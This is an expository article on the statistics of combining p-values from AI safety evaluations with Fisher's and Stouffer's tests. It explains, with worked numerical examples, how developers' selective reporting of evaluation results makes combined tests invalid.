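# Combining p-values from AI safety evaluations when some results go unreported: the validity of Fisher's and Stouffer's tests

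## P-values, safety evaluations and unreported results

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming some hypothesis is true. Researchers often want to combine p-values from separate studies into a single one that sums up the evidence. Statisticians have had tests for this for about a century, and the two best known are named after the statistician Ronald Fisher and the sociologist Samuel Stouffer. Both tests assume that the analyst has every result, or at least that nobody looked at the results before deciding which ones to report.

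That assumption may not hold for AI models. The companies that build them run many of the safety tests themselves and decide what to publish, usually in a system card, the document that reports a model's capability and safety evaluations. A reader who combines the published results may therefore be using a selected sample.

### From harmful answers to a p-value

A safety evaluation is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that testers give a model, and a rule for scoring the responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes a typical one. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reported the share of responses that did not help with the harm.

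Suppose testers put the same 200 harmful requests to an old model and a new one. The old model gives 24 harmful answers (12%) and the new model gives 11 (5.5%). The new model looks safer, but a different 200 requests would have produced different counts and might have made the old model look safer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score is then an estimate with an error that one can calculate.

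The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject, in this case that the new model is no safer than the old one. For a yes/no score with rate s on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 2.3 percentage points for the old model and 1.6 for the new one. The standard error of the difference between the models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.8 points. Dividing the observed difference of 6.5 points by its standard error gives a z-score of 2.32. If the two models were equally safe, the probability of a z-score of 2.32 or more would be 0.01, which is the p-value.

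This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only results in which the new model looks safer. A two-sided test would also count equally large differences in the other direction, and would give 0.02. A one-sided p-value is close to 1 when the new model does much worse than the old one.

The calculation above ignored something useful, namely that both models faced the same requests. Suppose that both failed on 7 of them, the old model alone failed on 17 and the new model alone on 4. Miller recommends working with the difference on each question, because models tend to agree about which questions are hard, and that shared difficulty then cancels out. On these counts the paired calculation lowers the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.002. (An exact version, which asks how often a fair coin lands heads four times or fewer in 21 tosses, gives 0.004.)

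The opposite error is to treat related prompts as independent. If the 200 requests are 50 scenarios phrased four ways each, they carry less information than 200 separate ones. Miller found that allowing for such clusters could make the standard error more than three times as large on a real reading-comprehension evaluation. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the unpaired example were half its proper size, the true z-score would be 1.16 and the p-value 0.12 instead of 0.01.

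### What a p-value promises

When the null hypothesis is true and the data are continuous, a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.81 and 0.82. This follows from the definition of a p-value. A p-value is 0.01 or less when the result is among the most extreme 1% of results under the null hypothesis, which happens with probability 0.01. In the same way, for any number u between 0 and 1, the p-value is at most u with probability u.

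In safety evaluations, harmful answers are counted in whole numbers, so the p-value can take only certain values and cannot be perfectly uniform. An exact test still keeps the probability that p is at most u at or below u. The uniform distribution also assumes that the two models are equally safe, while the null hypothesis of "no safer" includes the case where the new model is less safe. In that case, one-sided p-values bunch towards 1, which makes the test even less likely to wrongly find the new model safer.

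Because p-values are uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, someone who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 will wrongly reject a true one at most 5% of the time. The frequency of these wrong rejections, also called Type I errors, is the false positive rate. A test is valid if its false positive rate is no higher than its stated level, which is always 5% here. A test's power is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is false.

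A test can be invalid even when every result is on the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a jailbreak evaluation, meaning a set of prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts, with instructions to break past GPT models. The older models refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI calls this expected, given how it obtained the prompts. But then a new model that was no safer overall, only vulnerable to different tricks, could also beat its predecessors on that set. Applied to the claim "no safer in general", the resulting p-value would be small far too often. (OpenAI does not make that claim from this evaluation, and says that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic.)

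### Why anyone would combine results

Evaluations of a few hundred prompts often have low power. If a new model cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 12% to 6%, an unpaired test on 200 prompts per model will detect the improvement about 68% of the time. If the true rate falls only to 9%, the test will detect the improvement about 25% of the time.

If five such evaluations each have 24 harmful answers from the old model and 18 from the new, each has a p-value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence. Pooling the five gives 120 against 90 on 1,000 prompts, with a p-value of about 0.014. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, says the general motive for combining results is that noise in separate measurements tends to average out, while a real effect remains. He also notes that pooling is often impractical because researchers often publish only summaries of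 their data. Even with the raw scores, there may be no sensible way to pool them, since one evaluation may count refusals while another grades whole conversations. P-values can be combined without pooling the raw scores.

System cards contain many results that could be combined. The harmlessness chapter of the card for Fable 5.1 alone has nine evaluations, covering topics from single harmful requests to suicide and self-harm, political even-handedness and election integrity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a set of evaluations each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, plus "additional informational assessments". Many of the differences that system cards report are small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests, slightly worse on election integrity but within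 the margin of error, and slightly more even-handed on political prompts. It is hard to tell by eye whether these differences add up to a safer model, a less safe one, or no change.

The simplest way to combine results uses only their direction. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. If the two models were equally safe and each category were an independent fair coin toss, the probability of six wins out of six would be 1/64, or about 0.016. The six wins together are stronger evidence than any one of them. The odds may not be even, though, because OpenAI drew these prompts from especially challenging cases in real use.

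A combined p-value is used to test the global null hypothesis, which holds that every null hypothesis in the set is true. Here, that means the new model is no safer on any of the evaluations. A small combined p-value is evidence that the model is safer on at least one evaluation. It does not establish that the model is safer on most of them, or on the one that a particular reader cares about, and the model could still have become worse on some.

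### Selective reporting

The six-coin calculation also assumes that only six categories were tested. Suppose a developer had tested ten, found an improvement in six, and published only those six. The published record would look the same, but ten fair coins give six or more heads 38% of the time, so those six results would no longer be evidence of a real improvement.

Scargle, an astrophysicist at NASA, was writing about medicine, social science and psychic research, where unreported results affect whole literatures. By his definition, publication bias exists if the probability that a study becomes available for combined analysis depends on the study's results. The same criterion applies to AI developers, but the broader term "selective reporting" fits them better because most of what they publish appears outside journals.

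A combined test can remain valid however many results go unreported. If a developer ran 100 evaluations and published five chosen at random, readers would have less information, but the five p-values would still be uniform under the global null, and a combination of them would still be valid. The problem arises when the chance that readers see a result depends on what the result is, which can happen without bad faith.

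Scargle lists 14 steps between the start of a study and its use in a combined analysis. Someone must run the study to a stopping point fixed in advance, record all the data, analyse them, write the paper and submit it. The journal must accept the paper, the author must still want to publish it, and a later analyst must find it and include it. Each step involves a human decision that the result can influence. A safety evaluation goes through much the same steps, with fewer referees. An engineer who sees a bad score may suspect a bug in the scoring and rerun the test, but would not have suspected one after a good score. A team may retire an evaluation on which every recent model does well. An editor may cut a table because its result is inconclusive, or a reader collecting results may stop at the executive summary. All of these are selective reporting in Scargle's sense, whatever the motive.

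The card for Fable 5.1 contains two results that a selective publisher could have exploited by reporting only the favourable one. Anthropic ran the harmful requests once on the bare model and once with the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. Without the instructions, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. With them, the rates were 99.53% and 98.54%. For the null hypothesis that Fable 5.1 is no safer than Opus 5, a rough calculation from the published margins gives a one-sided p-value above 0.98 without the instructions and below one in a million with them. Anthropic reported both results, but if it had reported only the one with the instructions, readers would have had no way to guess the other.

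There is good evidence that selection on this scale occurs outside AI. The textbook chapter *Bias detection* cites a 1959 count of articles in four psychology journals, in which 286 of 294 rejected their null hypothesis. It also describes a more telling comparison, between ordinary psychology articles and Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone has collected the data. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. The two kinds may test different sorts of hypothesis, so selection may not explain all of this 52-point gap.

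Statisticians can correct for a large number of tests if they know the number. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer statistically significant after correction for all 36 possible pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, likewise found that claims about which of six models ranked higher held up only after an adjustment for multiple comparisons and for the questions that the models shared. Both could make these corrections because they knew how many models were being compared, whereas selective reporting hides the number of tests.

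### Five published results

Suppose, from here on, that a developer publishes five safety evaluations comparing a new model with its predecessor. The five results are independent, and each has a one-sided p-value of 0.01. Readers do not know how many other evaluations the developer ran. Let k be the number of results reported, here 5, and N the unknown number obtained. The N − k unreported results are the file drawer. The example is simpler than real system cards, which mostly report rates and margins of error, so readers have to calculate the p-values themselves.

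The strength of the evidence from five published p-values of 0.01 depends on N, the number of evaluations the developer ran. If N is 5, the evidence is overwhelming, because under the global null five independent p-values would all be 0.01 or lower with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If N is 500 and the developer published only the results that reached 0.01, the same five p-values are worthless as evidence, because 500 evaluations of a model no safer than its predecessor would produce, on average, five such results by chance.

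The five significant results also don't settle which case is closer to the truth. As *Bias detection* points out, a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five, so mixed results are normal even when the effect is real. Five evaluations with 80% power would all come out significant only about a third of the time. Seeing five successes and no failures therefore gives a reader some reason to wonder whether a sixth evaluation went unreported, but doesn't prove that one exists.

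A combined p-value is valid at the 0.05 level if, when the global null is true, it is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. To conclude that this holds for five published results of 0.01 from an unknown total N, a reader has to know or assume something about how those five came to be published.

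## Fisher's and Stouffer's tests and what they assume

A combined p-value is the probability, if the global null is true, of getting a set of p-values at least as extreme as the one observed. Calculating it requires a statistic that ranks every possible set from least to most extreme, and the distribution of that statistic under the global null. Fisher's test ranks sets by the product of their p-values, with smaller products counting as more extreme. The combined p-value is larger than the product itself. For example, five p-values of 0.01 have a product of one in ten billion, but the combined p-value must also count other sets that are at least as extreme, such as four p-values of 0.03 and one of 0.0001, which have an even smaller product. Stouffer's test converts the p-values to z-scores and ranks sets by the sum.

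### Fisher's test

Fisher's statistic for k p-values is

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the minus sign makes X large when the p-values are small.

If the p-values are independent and uniform, X has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. A chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of m squared, independent standard normal variables. Hemerik (2026) gives a short proof in *Multiple Testing*. For any c above zero, −ln p is greater than c when p is less than e^(−c), which happens with probability e^(−c), so −ln p has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Doubling it gives a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, and adding k independent variables of this kind gives a chi-squared variable with 2k. Fisher's formula includes the factor of 2 only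 so that X has this standard distribution.

The combined p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2k degrees of freedom is at least X. Because 2k is even, a pocket calculator is enough. If c is the product of the p-values and L = −ln c, the combined p-value is

c × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

Suppose four evaluations have p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. They add 6.44, 4.61, 3.22 and 2.41 to Fisher's statistic, for a total of 16.67. With eight degrees of freedom, the test rejects the global null at the 5% level when the statistic is at least 15.51. The four results are therefore jointly significant, with a combined p-value of 0.034, although only the first is significant alone.

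### Stouffer's test

The comparison of two models on 200 harmful requests started from a z-score of 2.32 and turned it into a p-value of 0.01. Stouffer's test runs that step backwards. Each p-value becomes the z-score

zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, smaller p-values become positive z-scores, and larger ones become negative. The statistic is

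Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

Tausk (2022) explains in *On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables* that a uniform p-value converts to a standard normal z-score. The sum of k independent z-scores is normal with variance k, so dividing it by √k gives a statistic Z with variance 1. The combined p-value is 1 − Φ(Z).

The same four p-values convert to z-scores of 1.751, 1.282, 0.842 and 0.524. Dividing their sum, 4.40, by √4 gives a combined z-score of 2.20 and a combined p-value of 0.014.

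In this form, an evaluation with 100 prompts counts as much as one with 1,000. A weighted version multiplies each z-score by a weight wᵢ and divides the sum by √(w₁² + … + wₖ²), so the result is still standard normal under the global null. *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values* credits this version to Lipták. The usual weight is the square root of the sample size, because the z-score for a given true difference grows, on average, with that square root. For example, if an evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a p-value of 0.04 and one with 100 prompts has a p-value of 0.40, the combined p-value is 0.078 without weights and 0.040 with them. If the two p-values were swapped, the weighted result would be 0.22.

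If all the evaluations measure a difference on the same scale and each weight is 1 divided by the standard error, the weighted test is the same as testing the precision-weighted average of the differences, which is the standard method of meta-analysis. The best weights also depend on the true effect size in each study, but *Optimally weighted Z test* points out that analysts rarely know this. It also describes simulations by Whitlock, who treated the p-value from the pooled raw data as the ideal. The weighted z-score test came closer to that p-value than Fisher's test or the unweighted z-score test did.

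### One extreme result or several moderate ones

Stouffer's test gives a smaller combined p-value than Fisher's for the four p-values above, but a larger one for 0.0001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For this second set, Fisher's statistic is 18.42 + 1.39 + 1.02 + 0.71 = 21.54, which gives a combined p-value of 0.006. The z-scores are 3.719, 0, −0.253 and −0.524, so Stouffer's Z is 1.47 and the combined p-value is 0.071, which is not significant.

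Fisher's test responds to one extreme result because a large p-value cannot lower its statistic. Even a p-value of 0.99 adds 0.02. With four results, one p-value of 0.0004 is enough to reject the global null whatever the other three are. Stouffer's test responds to agreement among many results because every p-value above 0.5 lowers its sum. Owen (2009) notes in *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* that a single opposing result can cancel any finite total.

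The five small evaluations with p-values of about 0.16 each are the same size and show the same difference, so Stouffer's test gives the same combined p-value as pooling the raw data, 0.014. Fisher's test gives 0.053, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

Other tests for combining p-values include Tippett's, which uses only the smallest p-value; Wilkinson's, which in its simplest form uses only the largest; and Edgington's, which uses the sum of all the p-values. All five tests give the following combined p-values for the two sets above and the running example.

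| Test | Statistic | 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.0001, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | Five of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tippett | Smallest p-value | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |
| Fisher | Product of p-values | 0.034 | 0.006 | 1.4 in a million |
| Stouffer | Sum of z-scores | 0.014 | 0.071 | 1 in 10 million |
| Edgington | Sum of p-values | 0.007 | 0.37 | 2.6 in a billion |
| Wilkinson | Largest p-value | 0.008 | 0.24 | 1 in 10 billion |

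For the running example, the combined p-values range from barely significant to one in ten billion. None of them is a mistake, because each test has a false positive rate of exactly 5% when the p-values are independent and uniform. They differ because the tests use different criteria for which sets of p-values are most extreme.

### Choosing a test

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved that no single method of combining p-values is optimal in general. According to Owen, Birnbaum's only requirement was that a test which rejects the global null should still reject it if any of the p-values were smaller. Every test that meets this requirement is optimal against some alternative, meaning some way for the global null to be false.

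Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, worked out which alternative hypotheses each test suits. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem showing that the most powerful test against a fully specified alternative ranks data by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how probable the data are under the alternative divided by how probable they are under the null.

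Stouffer's test is the most powerful when, under the alternative, every z-score is normal with variance 1 and the same positive mean μ. The log-likelihood ratio is then μ(z₁ + … + zₖ) − kμ²/2, which depends on the data only through the sum of the z-scores. Fisher's test is the most powerful when the p-values instead have a density proportional to p^(a−1), for some a between 0 and 1, because the log-likelihood ratio is then a constant plus (1 − a) times the sum of −ln p. This density rises steeply as p approaches zero, and typical samples mix a few tiny p-values with unremarkable ones.

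As a rule of thumb, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy suggest Stouffer's test for data that are roughly normal, and Fisher's for positive quantities, such as waiting times, that are larger under the alternative. A difference between two refusal rates on several hundred prompts is roughly normal, which favours Stouffer's test if the new model improved by a similar amount on every evaluation. If the developer fixed one weakness that only one evaluation covers, Fisher's test is more likely to detect the change. Owen describes Fisher's test as the more widely used, and Birnbaum treated it as a kind of default.

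The choice of test also matters with real data. *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (Held, Hofmann and Pawel, 2025) combined seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The two-sided p-value was 0.003 with Fisher's test, 0.18 with Edgington's and 0.77 with Wilkinson's. A precision-weighted average, which amounts to a weighted Stouffer's test, gave 0.0001. Most of the disagreement arises because the trials differed greatly in size and the unweighted tests count them all equally. The largest trial had 1,007 patients and strongly favoured the drugs, while the two trials that pointed clearly the other way had 19 and 29 patients.

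Held and colleagues also drew attention to a property they call orientation. If the question is whether the new model is less safe instead of safer, each p-value p becomes 1 − p, but Fisher's combined p-value does not become 1 minus its old value. For p-values of 0.0001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is 0.006 for "safer" and 0.69 for "less safe", which do not add up to 1. In an extreme case, two evaluations with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.9999 give a Fisher p-value of 0.001 in both directions. This result is correct as a test of the global null, since the model seems to have improved on one evaluation and got worse on the other, but it is useless for deciding whether the model is safer overall.

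Of the five tests that Held and colleagues compared, only Edgington's gives a result that does not depend on the orientation. Stouffer's test, which was not among the five, has the same property because reversing the orientation only changes the sign of Z. Both tests give 0.5 for the pair 0.0001 and 0.9999. The drawback of Edgington's test is that it is hard to satisfy when one p-value is large. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that when two p-values sum to at most 1, the combined p-value is half the square of their sum. If either p-value is above 0.32, the test therefore cannot reject the global null at the 5% level, however small the other one is.

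### What a rejection means

Rejecting the global null with either test means concluding that at least one of the null hypotheses is false. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical studies, warn that an effect in a single study can be enough to reject it. For example, Fisher's test rejects the global null for the p-values 0.0001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, even though the last three evaluations show no sign of improvement.

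The claim that a new model is safer on all five evaluations needs a different test. The null hypothesis is that the model is no safer on at least one of them, and the p-value is the largest of the five. In the running example, that p-value is 0.01 if the developer ran only those five evaluations. A reader could therefore make the stronger claim, but the evidence for it is far weaker than a p-value of 1.4 in a million would provide.

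A tiny combined p-value doesn't mean the improvement is large. Suppose five evaluations each give both models a million prompts, and each time the rate of harmful answers falls from 12% to 11.9%. Each p-value is about 0.015, and Stouffer's combined p-value is about one in two million, though no user would notice the improvement. McKenzie and Brennan note that combined p-values do not distinguish large studies of small effects from small studies of large effects. They also caution that when the studies are few and small, failure to reject the global null is not evidence that all the effects are zero.

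### Valid and independent p-values

Both tests need p-values that are valid at every level, not just at 5%, meaning that a true null hypothesis gives a p-value of c or less with probability at most c. If the individual p-values are valid and independent, the combined p-value is valid too. Tausk shows that this holds for any test whose combined p-value rises with each individual one. P-values that are too large therefore reduce power but do not produce extra false positives.

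P-values that are slightly too small are more dangerous, because the errors can add up. Suppose a developer's prompts tilt every comparison towards the new model by 0.3 standard errors, which is less than one percentage point in the 200-request example. The false positive rate of a single test rises from 5% to 9%. Combining five such evaluations with Stouffer's test raises it to 17%, and combining twenty raises it to 38%, because the tilt in Z grows in proportion to √k while the standard deviation of Z stays the same.

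The p-values must also be one-sided and test for an effect in the same direction. Five two-sided p-values of 0.02 could come from five improvements, or from three improvements and two deteriorations, and Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas would give the same result in both cases. To convert a two-sided p-value, an analyst halves it if the result favours the new model, and otherwise subtracts half of it from 1. Where a study reports only "p < 0.05", McKenzie and Brennan suggest using 0.05, which is conservative.

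Independence matters because both formulas count each p-value as separate evidence. If a developer published the same evaluation five times under different names, with a p-value of 0.01 each time, Fisher's test would give a combined p-value of 1.4 in a million, even though all five came from one evaluation. Partial overlap has a similar but smaller effect, and Hemerik warns that Fisher's test tends to reject too often when p-values are positively related. McKenzie and Brennan say that each study should contribute only one outcome.

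### P-values from counts

P-values calculated from counts can cause a problem for Stouffer's test. If the old model gave no harmful answers in an evaluation, the new model cannot do better, so an exact one-sided p-value for improvement is 1, whatever the new model does. Since Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so is Stouffer's sum, and the combined p-value is 1 regardless of the other results. Adding one such evaluation to the five in the running example would raise Fisher's p-value only from 1.4 to 6.8 in a million, because ln 1 is 0 and the extra result adds two degrees of freedom without changing the statistic.

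Tausk mentions a simple repair by Brown, which replaces any p-value above 0.98 with 0.98. This removes the infinite z-score but makes some p-values smaller than they should be, so validity is no longer strictly guaranteed. Contador and Wu (2025) offer a more principled repair in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*. A discrete p-value stands for a range of continuous ones, and Contador and Wu replace its z-score with the average z-score over that range. If the p-value is 1 with probability 0.6 under the null hypothesis, it stands for everything from 0.4 to 1, and its z-score becomes −0.64 instead of minus infinity. The averaged z-scores vary less than standard normal ones, so they also narrow the reference distribution to match. Their method is approximate, and its false positive rate approaches 5% as the number of results grows.

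Fisher's test can handle a p-value of 1, but it can lose nearly all its power when many p-values are discrete. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) applies the test to 58 days of login records from the network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of hired attackers had used four of the roughly 18,000 computers. The paper scores each computer by combining the p-values for its new connections. With ordinary p-values, Fisher's test ranked the attackers' busiest computer joint 8,118th, with a combined p-value of about 1. With mid-p-values, which count only half the probability of the exact result observed, Fisher's statistic ranked the computer second, although its combined p-value was still about 1. The plain average of the mid-p-values ranked it eighth, with a combined p-value of about one in ten million. Rejecting whenever a single mid-p-value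 is below 5% can give a false positive rate above 5%, so the paper derives new bounds that keep the combined test valid.

It is also unsafe to reverse a p-value by subtracting it from 1 when the data are counts. An exact p-value tends to be too large, so 1 − p tends to be too small. Tausk's example is a method that detects fraud in clinical trials by flagging patient groups that are suspiciously well matched. With 100 patients in each group and a trait that 5% of them have, the reversed p-value was tiny in about 38% of trials without fraud. A reader who wants to know whether a model has become less safe should recalculate each p-value from the counts instead of reversing the published one.

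### A set chosen without looking

The remaining assumption is that the choice of which results to combine doesn't depend on what they show. McKenzie and Brennan illustrate this with an invented review of 15 trials of maternity care, which together report 32 measures of patients' satisfaction, up to 11 in a single trial. Someone who picked one measure per trial after seeing the results could make the care look good or bad. The reviewers in the example write down beforehand which measure takes priority. Analysts also need to choose the weights and the test beforehand. An analyst who calculates both Fisher's and Stouffer's p-values and reports the smaller has a false positive rate between 5% and 10% when testing at the 5% level.

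An analyst can control those choices, but a reader of a system card can't control which results the developer published. Neither formula includes N, the number of evaluations the developer ran. In the running example, Fisher's test therefore gives a combined p-value of 1.4 in a million, and Stouffer's gives 1 in 10 million, whether the developer ran five evaluations or ran 500 and published only the five that reached 0.01.

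## How selective reporting changes the null distribution

Fisher's and Stouffer's tests both compare the published p-values with independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Selective reporting makes this comparison wrong, because the published p-values are no longer uniform when the null hypothesis is true. Their distribution depends on the developer's rule for choosing what to publish.

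### The selection function

The selection function s(p) is the probability that a developer reports a result with p-value p. Scargle writes it as a function of the z-score, but the p-value form used by Sood (2024) in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* is more convenient here.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform. The probability that it lands in a tiny interval of width dp around p, and that the developer then reports it, is s(p) dp. The probability that the developer reports the result at all is the average of s(p) over all p-values, A = ∫₀¹ s(u) du. Dividing the first by the second gives the density of a reported null p-value:

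f(p) = s(p) / A.

The probability that a reported null p-value is at most t is therefore

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du / ∫₀¹ s(u) du.

Under the null, the density of reported p-values has the same shape as the selection function, s(p). If s(p) is constant, the reported p-values are still uniform. If s(p) is three times as high near 0 as near 1, readers see three times as many p-values near 0 as near 1. The reporting ratio, η, is the highest value of s(p) divided by the lowest, so it is 1 when reporting does not depend on the result.

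A single test at the 5% level now has a false positive rate of F(0.05). For a combined test, the false positive rate is the probability that k independent draws from f, instead of from the uniform distribution, push the statistic past its usual threshold. This assumes that the developer decides separately whether to report each result.

Scargle thinks that nobody can know the real selection function, because too many human decisions go into it, and studies a few plausible shapes instead. The false positive rates below are likewise calculated from assumed selection rules, and nobody has measured them on real safety evaluations.

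### Only significant results are reported

Suppose the developer reports every result with a p-value of 0.05 or less and nothing else. Then A is 0.05, and a reported null p-value is uniform between 0 and 0.05. Every reported result is significant, even when the null is true, so the false positive rate among reported results is 100%. Sood uses this as the standard example of how ordinary tests fail after selection.

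Selective reporting can invalidate even a single p-value. The statistician M. J. Bayarri, who refereed Scargle's paper, pointed out that readers should allow for publication bias even when they have only one published experiment, and Scargle agreed.

If only results with p ≤ 0.05 are published, Fisher's and Stouffer's tests always reject the global null at the 5% level, even when it is true and however many results are combined. Each p-value adds at least 5.99 to Fisher's statistic, so five published results give at least 29.96, and the test rejects at 18.31. Each z-score is at least 1.645, so Stouffer's Z for k results is at least 1.645 × √k, and the test rejects at 1.645.

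If five null results selected in this way each contribute the average amount, Fisher's combined p-value is about 2 in 100,000 and Stouffer's is about 2 in a million. Scargle works through a larger example with 1,000 studies of a nonexistent effect. About 50 reach significance by chance and get published, with an average z-score of 2.06. Multiplying that average by √50 gives a combined z-score of 14.6 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Scargle chose 1,000 studies for illustration and doesn't suggest that this is realistic.

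A developer whose model was no safer than its predecessor would need about 20 evaluations to get one publishable result, or about 100 to get five. This reporting rule also removes the extra protection that one-sided p-values normally give when the new model is actually less safe, because the developer would only need to run more evaluations. If the new model were worse by one standard error on every evaluation, about one in 245 would still be significant in its favour, and readers would see only that one.

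Brilhante, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values*, use a real example of 25 p-values from a paper by van Aert and colleagues. Of these, 23 are below 0.05 and the largest is 0.069. Fisher's statistic is 184.4, against a threshold of 67.5, and Stouffer's Z is 9.7. Brilhante and colleagues then assume that the p-values are uniform between 0 and some cutoff, estimate the cutoff as 0.0718, and divide every p-value by it. The combined p-values become about 0.37 for Fisher's test and 0.14 for Stouffer's. Selection alone could therefore have produced these 25 results, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the cutoff is estimated from the same data and a weak real effect could leave a similar pattern.

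A developer might instead publish only the five smallest of its N p-values. These five are not independent, because each had to be smaller than every unreported p-value. But given the value of the sixth-smallest, the five are independent and uniform between 0 and that value. Publishing the best five therefore works like publishing every p-value below a cutoff that depends on N.

### Other results are reported sometimes

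Few developers would hide every non-significant result. A milder rule is to report all the significant results and a fraction 1/η of the rest. Scargle also studied this rule, calling it a step selection function.

Suppose η = 10, so that a non-significant result has a 10% chance of publication. The arithmetic is easier if we describe the same rule as a random choice made before each evaluation. With probability 0.1 the developer commits to publishing any result, and with probability 0.9 it commits to publishing only a significant one. Under the null, p-values published under the first commitment are uniform between 0 and 1, as they would be without selective reporting, while those published under the second are uniform between 0 and 0.05.

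Under the global null, an evaluation produces a published committed result with probability 0.1 and a published filtered one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Filtered results therefore make up 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of published results. Among ten published results, the number of filtered ones, a, follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.31.

Under the null, a filtered p-value, meaning one reported only if it is below 0.05, is distributed as 0.05 times a uniform variable. It therefore adds 5.99 more to Fisher's statistic, on average, than an unfiltered p-value. If *a* of ten results are filtered, the rejection rate of Fisher's test at the 5% level is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom exceeds 31.41 − 5.99*a*. For Stouffer's test, each filtered z-score has a mean of 2.06 instead of 0, and the rejection rate can be estimated with a normal approximation.

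| Filtered results among the ten | Probability | Fisher rejects | Stouffer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% | 15% |
| 2 | 22% | 49% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 86% | 64% |
| 4 | 21% | 99% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 17% | 100% | 99% |

Averaged over the rows, the false positive rate is 74% for Fisher's test and 62% for Stouffer's. The rate is higher for Fisher's test because three filtered results are usually enough to make it reject the null hypothesis, even when the other seven are unremarkable.

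With η = 2, the developer publishes half of its non-significant results. Under the null, only 4.8% of the published results then effectively come from a distribution restricted to significant results. For ten published results, the false positive rate is 13% for Fisher's test and 11% for Stouffer's. Neither test is valid, but the error is much smaller than when the developer publishes no non-significant results.

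Scargle concludes from the step model that even a very small file drawer causes a large bias, unless non-significant studies are nearly as likely to be published as significant ones. The formula behind that conclusion mistakenly divides by the number of significant studies instead of the number of published ones. It gives average published z-scores of 1.86 for η = 10 and 1.03 for η = 2, but the correct averages are 0.64 and 0.10. Partial reporting is therefore less harmful per result than the formula implies. Scargle's calculation for the strict cutoff is correct, because there the published studies are the significant ones.

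### The best of several attempts is reported

A developer can also publish a result for every evaluation and still report selectively. Suppose a team runs each evaluation m times, independently, and reports the run with the smallest p-value. The smallest of m uniform p-values is above t only if all m are above t, which happens with probability (1 − t)ᵐ. So

F(t) = 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ, with density f(p) = m(1 − p)^(m−1).

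When only the smallest p-value from m independent runs is reported, it follows a Beta(1, m) distribution under the null hypothesis. The selection function is (1 − p)^(m−1), the probability that the other m − 1 runs all have larger p-values. With two runs, this function falls linearly from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, with no jump at 0.05. A single test at the 0.05 level then has a false positive rate of 9.75% with two runs and 23% with five.

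Brilhante and colleagues call the smaller of two p-values a "fake" p-value, unlike a genuine one, which is uniform. They call a mixture of fake and genuine p-values a Mendel distribution, because Ronald Fisher suspected in 1936 that someone had adjusted Gregor Mendel's data on heredity to fit the theory.

If all ten published results are the better of two attempts, the false positive rate is about 39% for Fisher's test and 56% for Stouffer's. With five published results, each the best of five attempts, the rates are nearly 80% for Fisher's and about 93% for Stouffer's.

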